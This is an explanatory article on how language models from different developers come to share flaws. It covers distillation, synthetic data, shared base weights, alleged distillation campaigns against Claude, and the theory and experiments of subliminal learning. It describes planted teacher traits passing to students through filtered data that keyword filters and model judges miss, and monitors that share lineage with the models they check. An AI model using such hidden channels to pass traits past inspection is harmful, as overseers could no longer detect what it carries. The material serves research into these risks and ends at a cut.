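# How AI models from different developers come to share flaws: distillation, synthetic data and subliminal learning

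## Background: model lineages, distillation and shared flaws

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next. Many companies develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Models from different developers are often related, because developers routinely train new models on text written by existing ones, often another company's, and some start from a network that someone else has already trained. Developers do this to transfer useful abilities, but habits, preferences and errors can transfer too.

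### How developers build a language model

The network consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Before training, a program fills them with random values, so two runs of the same design start with different weights. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, predicting at each position the next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly documented models, lists about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text for the largest. The pretrained network, called the base model, continues texts fluently but makes a poor assistant.

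In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model further on prompts paired with answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Text from other models can enter at every training stage after the random start. Around 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote much of this data. The Allen Institute for AI published the data from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so readers can see where it used other models' text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training stage, a short continuation of pretraining on selected text, for which Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote worked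 reasoning. For the SFT of its reasoning model, the team used answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek R1.

Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning then made Olmo 3 worse, so the team instead paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and trained Olmo 3 to favour the better answer in each pair. In the reinforcement learning stage, Qwen3 32B graded open-ended chat answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Its grades determined which of Olmo 3's answers became more likely, even though Olmo 3 was not trained to imitate Qwen3 32B's own text at that stage.

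Full fine-tuning changes every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains an addition to each weight matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This reduces the memory and compute needed for fine-tuning and limits the change to at most 16 directions in that matrix.

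### Teachers, students and lineages

When one model writes training data for another, researchers call the first the teacher and the second the student. Distillation is training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. Synthetic data is a wider term that also covers practice problems or rewritten web pages, which a developer may request without wanting the student to resemble the teacher.

Two models share a base when they start from the same weights. A model family is a looser grouping of the models in one developer's series, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, and its members need not share a base. The six K2-Horizon models differ in size or design, and each began from its own initial weights, although four of them trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. For three of them, the K2 Team adopted the depth and width of Qwen3 models but not their weights, so they don't share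 a base with Qwen3. A model can also share a base with another developer's models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its own model R1.

A lineage is a line of models in which each later model starts from an earlier one's weights or trains on its outputs. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for chains in which each model's outputs train the next. Lineages can branch and merge. Olmo 3, for example, started from random weights but was trained on outputs of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

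### Training on probabilities and training on text

*KDFP* (2026) traces distillation to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used synthetic data to compress a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student), and to Hinton and colleagues, who in 2015 trained the student to match the teacher's whole output distribution. Both methods are still used, and they differ in how much information about the teacher each training example carries.

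Given the unfinished sentence "The animal I like best is the", a teacher model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.40 to "dog", 0.30 to "cat", 0.05 to "owl", and the rest to other tokens. When a student model trains on these full probabilities, called soft labels, its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens v of P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v)), where P is the teacher's probability and Q is the student's. This penalty is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In training on sampled text, or hard labels, the teacher draws a single token y and the student's penalty is −log Q(y).

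Averaged over many samples, the penalty on sampled text equals the divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the student, so both methods train the student towards the same distribution, though sampling is noisier. Training on the full distribution includes the 0.05 for "owl" every time, while only one sampled sentence in twenty contains the word. A developer can remove that evidence from sampled text by deleting every sentence that mentions owls. The same filter doesn't work on data with full probabilities, because a sentence that ends in "dog" still comes with the probability of "owl".

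In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small open models on either a teacher's sampled text or its full probabilities. Preferences passed more consistently, and after less training, from the full probabilities. For that method they used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. The sampled text consisted of number sequences, while the probabilities came from ordinary prose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

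The choice of method depends on access to the teacher. Using its full probabilities requires its weights or internal outputs, which proprietary models do not offer. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore assumes that outsiders have only the text they obtain through a paid interface. Models from different families also usually divide text into different tokens, so Tang and her co-authors had to restrict the comparison to tokens that both vocabularies shared. For these reasons, distillation between competitors usually relies on text. Distillation within one company faces neither obstacle and is common. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemma 3 learned from a larger model that Google has not identified, and the smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones in the same family.

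### Idiosyncratic and systematic flaws

Suppose five developers each sell a model that checks invoices. Developer A's model adds the tax twice when an invoice combines a discount with a foreign currency, which happens about once in a hundred invoices. The other four models handle these invoices correctly. A customer who sends every invoice to all five models and takes the majority answer avoids the error, and can identify the faulty model because its answer differs from the rest. This is an idiosyncratic flaw, one that arises in a single lineage for reasons specific to that lineage.

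Suppose A's model is otherwise the best of the five, and the other four developers train their next versions on its answers. If those versions pick up the habit, all five models add the tax twice on the same invoices. One time in a hundred, the vote is unanimous and wrong, and no disagreement prompts anyone to check. The flaw is now systematic, meaning that many lineages share it and fail together.

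A student model may pick up only part of its teacher's flaw, or none of it. How often a rare flaw spreads to most models on the market depends on how many developers use the same teacher and how reliably such traits transfer. A shared flaw also doesn't prove that models are related. Models from five developers who never used each other's models could all make the same mistake because their training data included the same misleading web pages.

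Anyone who uses several suppliers as a safeguard is relying on each model's flaws being idiosyncratic rather than shared. Examples include a bank that keeps a second company's model in reserve, a public agency that compares two models' answers before acting, and a developer who has one model monitor another. Olmo 3 shows how easily a model can become related to its checker. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers in Olmo 3's preference data and then graded Olmo 3's chat answers. If Olmo 3 had picked up a bad habit from the preferred answers, the grader might well have had the same habit. Ettinger and colleagues do not report such a case, but the setup was poorly suited to catching one.

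### Three routes from one model to another

Models come to share flaws most directly by sharing weights. A developer downloads a released network and fine-tunes it, or builds a new version on top of its own previous one. The new model starts with every trait of the old one, without having to learn them from training data, and keeps whatever the fine-tuning does not change.

In distillation and most uses of synthetic data, a developer deliberately trains its model on the outputs of a teacher model. The developer picks the teacher, usually because it is strong. For supervised fine-tuning, the K2 Team used the then newly released Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write both tasks and answers, and reports that this improved its models. A developer can also train on a model's outputs without querying it, by using data from a third party. The K2 Team used public web datasets from the chip company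 Nvidia, and about three quarters of the tokens it kept from them were model-generated rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs.

Developers also pick up model-written text from the web without knowing it. Vo and colleagues point out that scraped data contain more and more of this text, so a chain of teachers and students can form inadvertently. Olmo 3's mid-training data include a crawl of scientific and educational sites made between September 2024 and June 2025, when chatbots were already in wide use. Developers don't choose which models' text ends up in such a crawl, and nobody can list those models.

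The remedy depends on how the flaw was passed on. Cleaning the new training data does little to remove a flaw inherited through the weights. A developer who deliberately trains on another model's outputs can change teachers, remove examples that show or mention an unwanted trait (filtering), or keep a prompt but replace its answer with another teacher's (answer swapping). A developer who trains on text from the open web would first have to recognise which pages a model wrote.

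### Visible and hidden transmission

Filtering can remove a trait only if a reader can see it in the data, which is often the case. When the K2 Team had GPT-OSS write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", frequently followed by a rocket emoji, and the team removed the phrase. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that mentioned other model developers, as well as reasoning that contained excessive Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

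The K2 Team left most of its synthetic pretraining data unverified, neither checking mathematical solutions against reference answers nor running the generated code. The team argues that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of sound tokens, and that the few bad ones amount to ordinary noise. This is reasonable for errors that vary from one document to the next, because they don't push the student in a consistent direction. The argument is weaker for an error that a teacher makes the same way every time, and the "Good luck!" exercises show how regularly a teacher can repeat a pattern.

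In hidden transmission, the student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible relation to that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which a student trained only on number sequences from a teacher with an induced fondness for owls often ends up with the same fondness. The kind of data that transmits the trait, here number sequences, is the carrier. Experimenters usually plant the trait in the teacher with a standing instruction, fine-tuning, or a steering vector, which is a direction added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour towards the trait.

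Whether a trait is "hidden" in ordinary prose depends on who inspects the text and how. In one line of experiments, a teacher model with a planted preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions. A keyword filter and a model acting as judge then discard every answer that seems to refer to the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire it. Yet Feng and colleagues note later findings that these answers keep faint traces of the preference, which people and model judges can often identify by reading them. The traces seem to vary with the model that wrote the text. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the same bias appeared in different vocabulary depending on which model had generated the data. A list of suspicious words made for one teacher may therefore miss the same bias in text from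 another.

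## Documents: who trains on whose models and outputs

Developers disclose many links between model lineages in technical reports, data tables and licences. Competitors and governments allege other links, some of which the accused deny. The lineages look far more entangled when these allegations are counted along with the disclosures.

### Teachers that developers name

Developers of open models are the most forthcoming about their teacher models. Ettinger and colleagues disclosed the teachers of Olmo 3, and the K2 Team disclosed those of K2-Horizon. Nvidia, which releases its Nemotron models, used some of the same teachers. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the company's engineers collected 88,600 science and mathematics questions as seeds, then had two sizes of Qwen3, along with DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, write new questions in three rounds.

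Developers train on model outputs because doing so can raise benchmark scores. In an experiment reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia continued pretraining a Nemotron base model for 100 billion tokens and measured the effect of adding synthetic questions and answers. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 30.8% to 41.9%, while average mathematics scores barely moved. The team had used the training questions of public benchmarks as seeds and copied their answer formats, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. Even so, a developer who refuses synthetic data will score lower than it could on the tests that customers use to compare models.

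Nvidia publishes much of its synthetic data, and anyone who trains on it is also training on the outputs of the models Nvidia used to generate it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on one of these collections, Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated the collection's science questions and step-by-step solutions, as well as exercises in logic and reading comprehension. Under the dataset's licence, anyone who distributes a model trained on the data must also observe the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. This requirement leaves a record of the data's origins, but only for models that someone distributes or makes public.

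*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same collection in its data table. The collection's mathematics, code and general parts make up about 6.7% of the training mix, and the developers repeat the mathematics five times and the code six times. Repetition gives extra weight to any error that a teacher model makes consistently. Nvidia's synthetic code reviews, code questions and rewritten programs supply roughly another 3.5%. Both models' developers call them "sovereign", which usually means independent of foreign suppliers, but much of the text the models learned from came from Chinese models through an American company.

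All the links in this table are admitted:

| Student | Named teachers | What the teachers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Fine-tuning answers, preference pairs, grades, rewritten web pages |
| K2-Horizon | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Pretraining text, fine-tuning tasks and answers |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | Two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 | Science and mathematics questions |
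| EngGPT2 | Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, through Nvidia's data | Questions, solutions, reasoning exercises |
| German-English model | Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, through Nvidia's data | The same collection |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning for fine-tuning |

A Qwen or DeepSeek model appears in every row, but the table covers only developers who publish their recipes, so it doesn't show that the whole industry uses them as teachers. Developers of proprietary models disclose much less. Among open models, a consistent error in Qwen3 or DeepSeek V3 could have entered the training data of at least four other developers' models.

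### Alleged distillation of American models

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has alleged the largest transfers on record. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's answer. Anthropic attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

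That was in February. The volumes in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Accused developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
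| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days, and for Alibaba and Moonshot they assume activity on all 92 days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic had earlier told two senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the later count, so the two totals can't be added together. The later count includes July, and by then Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

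A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much training text a student received. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured from Claude. Xiaomi allegedly had Claude write both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model, and also judge the quality of answers. In the February account, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to replace politically sensitive answers with ones that would satisfy Chinese censors. If these descriptions are accurate, Claude wrote, edited and graded text for its competitors, and its habits could have influenced a student through each task. The censorship example also shows why a student need not resemble its teacher, since DeepSeek would have used Claude's writing skill to instil behaviour that Claude doesn't have by default.

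Documents that name a teacher model may be wrong, because two developers allegedly presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days and showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected requests from users of coding tools. A customer who compared Kimi's answers with Claude's during those ten days could have been comparing Claude with itself. A developer who bought Kimi's answers as training data could have named the wrong teacher in good faith.

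Anthropic's evidence is stronger on who sent the requests than on what happened to the answers. For the February cases, the company cites IP addresses, shared payment methods, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It also states that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though it cannot observe Alibaba's training runs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has used the findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Its traffic counts may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

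OpenAI made a smaller accusation, with less evidence. It accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its visible answer. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts. Anthropic's total for Moonshot is more than 1,400 times as large, though the two companies counted different things. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. According to Anthropic, Google published an account of distillation attacks earlier in the year.

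### Government claims and Chinese denials

In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than the companies. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and allege that these six developers extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They also allege that distillation is the core of the six developers' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

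Some of the agencies' details are not credible. They say DeepSeek distilled R1 and V3 from other developers' models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have confused the original models with later versions under similar names, but a reader can't use the list to establish which models R1 was distilled from. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Moonshot would have had little need for a covert campaign to use that model, and the K2 Team openly used the larger version.

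The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic that Anthropic describes, the vast majority of requests went to Opus, another Claude series. Anthropic does describe an attempt to distil Fable, but by another company, Zhipu, which gave up and switched to other models. The two accounts could both be true if they cover different periods, but the evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Fable data is weaker than the agencies' confident wording suggests.

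That link was already in dispute. The Trump administration had accused Moonshot in July of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology, and China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, some of whom credited the model's own technical innovations.

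China's Ministry of Commerce issued a broader denial in September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the American accusations groundless and without legal basis, and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique. That defense amounts to a denial of wrongdoing, but it leaves open whether Alibaba's engineers trained Qwen on Claude's answers. The ministry added that American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and the published recipes for Olmo 3 and Nemotron Nano 2 support this claim.

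Admitted and alleged links can form longer chains if the dates fit. If DeepSeek trained V3 on American models' outputs, some of those models' traits could have passed through V3 into Nvidia's public dataset, and from there into EngGPT2 and the German-English model. The equivalent chain through Alibaba is harder to support. The agencies date Alibaba's alleged distillation of Claude to late 2025, but Nvidia had already used Qwen3 by August of that year, so any trait Qwen acquired that way would have come too late to reach Nemotron Nano 2.

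The US government has so far responded mainly with investigations, warnings and advice. The White House first alleged industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, and a House inquiry opened the following week, as MeriTalk reported. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation as of June. In September, the agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training.

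The last recommendation could spread flaws. A developer who follows it deliberately gives certain customers answers that make poor training data. Anthropic describes a market in which resellers record and sell customers' exchanges with Claude, and says that SenseTime bought such transcripts. Altered answers could reach buyers the developer never meant to target through the same market. If the changes were too subtle for the suspected distiller to notice, later buyers would probably miss them too.

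### Products built on another developer's weights

A company that builds on released weights doesn't need to query anyone's model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026. Qwen had the largest model ecosystem on the site. The figure covers the whole Qwen family, which includes many separately trained base models, so the derivatives don't all share one base.

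Price explains part of the appeal. Fortune (2026) put the cost of a million tokens of output at $50 for Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The magazine also reported that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, had acknowledged building its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi. The two models are therefore linked through their weights, which a customer could easily miss because the names are different.

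In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into such products. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere. In their foreword for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they warn that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They conclude that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

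Airbnb said in its answer that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families with running costs of at least $5,000 each, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely these models have spread.

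Whether DoorDash's 25 model families protect it against the failure of any one of them depends on whether they were trained on output from the same earlier models. If Anthropic and the agencies are right, several leading Chinese developers trained on text from the same American models, so a buyer who spreads its work across those developers gets less protection than it would if their models had been trained independently.

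Shared weights matter even more than shared teachers for passing on hidden signals. In theory, subliminal learning should work when teacher and student share a base, and products built on the same released model meet that condition even if their makers have no connection. If 1,000 companies each fine-tune the same Qwen release, their models form about 500,000 potential teacher-student pairs. In most of those pairs, neither model will ever be trained on the other's text. But some companies publish their models' outputs, and others collect training data from the web without knowing which model wrote it.

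Alibaba's QwQ-32B and its rival DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were both built from Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B wrote some of the answers in the training data that the Allen Institute, an American developer, published for Olmo 3. The models and data are public, so another company could fine-tune DeepSeek's model on that data. It would then be training a student on text from a teacher with the same starting weights, but neither the dataset's name nor the model's would show that the teacher and student share a base.

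The chairmen's recommendations reflect their concern about Chinese influence. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the 12, including an American open-weight programme, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, and an AI bill of materials. A bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components, would help with shared flaws if it recorded the exact base model and the teachers. Replacing Chinese models with an American alternative would do less, because if most companies moved from Qwen to a single American base model, their products would still share that model's flaws.

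### From a training record to an inherited flaw

Even a complete and accurate record of which models taught which wouldn't show that a flaw had passed from one to another. Fine-tuning may be too brief to instil a habit, filtering may remove the examples that carry it, and later training may erase it. To establish a transfer, researchers need to measure the student before and after it learns from the teacher, and compare it with a similar model that didn't.

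*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) makes such a comparison for a harmless habit, reasoning models' use of the word "wait" to interrupt and correct themselves. Qwen2.5-32B used the word less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. After DeepSeek fine-tuned it on reasoning text, the rate was 3.25. Other teams trained the same base model with reinforcement learning alone, and their models stayed below or near 0.01. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 91.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 89.5% for DeepSeek's distilled model. A model could therefore learn to solve the problems without picking up the habit, which suggests that the habit came from the teacher's text.

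The habit also survived further training. Light-R1-14B-DS, which started from one of DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, went from 3.77 uses of "wait" to 4.01 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can also remove the habit, as it did in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, where the rate fell from 0.16 to zero. If a document listed only "supervised fine-tuning" for both the DeepSeek and the Olmo model, readers couldn't tell that the habit had spread in one case and disappeared in the other.

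Anyone can count how often a model writes "wait", but a hidden preference leaves no such marker in the text. Developers also rarely publish a second version of a model trained on a different teacher's answers. To test whether a preference passes from one model to another, researchers have to give a teacher the preference themselves, then train otherwise identical students with and without that teacher's data.

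## Theory: why a hidden signal should work only within one base model

A preference for owls can pass through number sequences only if it slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes and the student learns the same preference from those changes. In most theories of subliminal learning, this works because the student starts from the weights the teacher had before it acquired the preference. A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter.

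### One training step from the same weights

Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights. Training the teacher on the trait shifts its weights by a small amount d, while the student's weights stay the same. Both then receive the same input, such as a request to continue a list of numbers.

Because the shift d in the weights is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. J contains the output's sensitivity to each weight, which is how much the output changes per unit increase in that weight. Jd is the sum of each weight's shift multiplied by its sensitivity.

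The student then takes one step of gradient descent, the basic training method, to reduce its error, defined here as half the squared gap between the two outputs. This changes each weight in proportion to the gap and to how sensitive the output is to that weight. The step is therefore η · Jᵀ(Jd), where η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and Jᵀ, the transpose of J, converts the output gap Jd into changes to the weights.

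The inner product of this step with d shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction. It is the sum, over all weights, of the student's change multiplied by the teacher's. A positive sum means the two directions partly agree. Here the sum is η · |Jd|², and a square is never negative. It is zero when the teacher's shift has no effect on the output in question. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the input, so the result holds for a request for numbers as well as a question about owls.

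In an example network with two weights and one output, the output's sensitivities to the weights are J = (1, 2). Training has shifted the teacher's weights by d = (0.1, 0), so the teacher's output is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 = 0.1 higher than the student's. At a learning rate of 0.2, the student's weights change by 0.2 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.02, 0.04).

A student with different starting weights might have an output with sensitivities of (−1, 2). To keep the comparison simple, we assume its output also starts 0.1 below the teacher's.

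| | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Student's sensitivities | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Gap to the teacher's output | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Student's step | (0.02, 0.04) | (−0.02, 0.04) |
| Inner product with d | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Gap after the step | 0 | 0 |

Both students now match the teacher's output exactly, but the student with different starting weights has moved its first weight in the opposite direction from the teacher's. For such a student, the inner product depends on both the effect of d on the teacher's output and the effect the same shift would have on the student's output. These effects can have opposite signs, as here, or the same sign. A student with sensitivities of (1, 3) would have moved the right way, so transfer is still possible from a different start, but it is not guaranteed.

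The guarantee concerns weights, and extending it to behaviour requires a further assumption, that the teacher acquired its trait in a single gradient step. In that case d points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and any small enough step that points partly along d strengthens the trait in the student too. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) describes the original theory of subliminal learning as resting on this assumption. Real teachers take many steps, and a student can then move towards the teacher's weights while the trait weakens. Suppose that the preference for owls rises with the first weight and falls at the same rate with the second. The teacher's preference rises by 0.1, but the preference of the student with the same starting weights changes by 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02.

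The calculation also sets no minimum size for the effect. The student in the example matches the teacher's output after covering only a fifth of the teacher's shift, and then has nothing more to learn from that input. Madl (2026) likewise notes in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the original theory establishes whether transfer can happen, but not how much.

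### From one step to full training

Researchers have checked the calculation on small networks that read handwritten digits, where they can control the starting weights. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains only on its digit outputs. The student trains only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit during training. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues found that a student with the teacher's starting weights could then identify 75.16% of real digits. A student with different starting weights identified 9.52%, about the rate of guessing. Accuracy was just as poor when they froze the layers shared by the digit and extra outputs, so the digit-reading ability must have passed through those layers.

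The calculation covers a single training step, but a full run takes many, and the sensitivities change as the weights do. Kitkana and Arora followed 100 full runs and compared, at every step, the direction that copied the extra outputs with the direction that improved digit reading. The two agreed on about 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This small but consistent push was enough to teach the student to read digits. When the researchers removed the part of each step that improved digit reading, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

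Li and colleagues suggest why the push persists. When they extend the derivation to many steps, one term is still never negative, but changing sensitivities and the teacher's other training examples add terms that can be positive or negative. They assume that these other terms act as noise during training and average out. This assumption agrees with the measurements but doesn't follow from the algebra.

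Madl tried to predict how much would pass to the student from the cosine between the student's first training step and the teacher's whole shift, which can be calculated before the student trains. Across 54 kinds of noise image, this cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's eventual accuracy. For noise made up of fine detail, the predicted accuracy was 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected little transfer. The linear approximation behind the prediction became less accurate as the teacher's shift grew. When the teacher came from a different starting point, the cosine was zero or negative and the student's accuracy stayed at chance.

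*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) argues that even these small networks don't need closely matched starting weights. Tang and colleagues summarise its alternative as compatible output heads, the final layers that turn a network's internal activity into outputs. If that is right, two networks could share what matters for transfer even if most of their weights differ.

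### A preference as a single vector

Language models have billions of weights, too many to follow one by one, so work on these models concentrates on activations, the numbers a network computes from a particular input and passes from layer to layer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a teacher's planted preference amounts largely to one steering vector, which is added to its activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own.

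To measure the teacher's vector, they ran an unaltered model on number prompts twice, once with an instruction such as "You love cats" and once with a neutral one. They recorded the activations at the marker that opens the model's answer, subtracted the neutral activations from the others and averaged the differences over many prompts. For the student's vector, they subtracted the unaltered model's activations from the student's, with the neutral instruction in both cases. In symbols, with h for activations and x for a prompt:

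- teacher's vector = average of h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x), both in the unaltered model
- student's vector = average of h(neutral instruction, x) in the student − h(neutral instruction, x) in the unaltered model

Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's vector turned steadily towards the teacher's. When students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Vectors for different traits overlap because they all come from number prompts, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the part common to all traits. The rest of each student's vector was still close to its own teacher's and typically almost perpendicular to other teachers'.

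Similar vectors could be a by-product of training, so the next experiments added and removed them. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while it wrote numbers under the cat instruction, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. A model with the vector added but no cat instruction wrote numbers that passed the preference on. Adding the student's vector to the unaltered model made it favour cats without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference. Because some of the preference remained, the vector isn't the whole mechanism, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge.

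A vector that makes a model favour cats also changes unrelated computations, including which numbers the model chooses. Filtering out every mention of cats doesn't remove this effect from the numbers. Adding the teacher's vector to the unaltered model improved its predictions of the teacher's numbers by about 32% as much as giving it the cat instruction did. A student with the same weights can therefore reduce its training error by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a model with different weights, a cat vector would change the numbers differently, so learning it wouldn't bring the student's numbers closer to the teacher's.

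Students learned even random vectors from a steered teacher's numbers, though these vectors produced no recognisable trait. A student can therefore learn a vector without showing a trait, which helps explain why some preferences fail to pass. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original model named the animal when they added its vector, and how often a trained student named it. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of those preferences passed. The peacock vector worked well, but the student hadn't acquired the preference after two passes through the data and needed ten to reach a rate close to the vector's.

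The correlation across the 16 animals may partly reflect how strongly each teacher showed its preference. In a small model called Pythia-160M, Tang and colleagues also found that effective vectors went with successful transfer, but the association disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. The result doesn't carry over directly, because their teachers differed in how they had been fine-tuned, whereas Blank and colleagues compared animals.

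### Vectors in Qwen and OLMo

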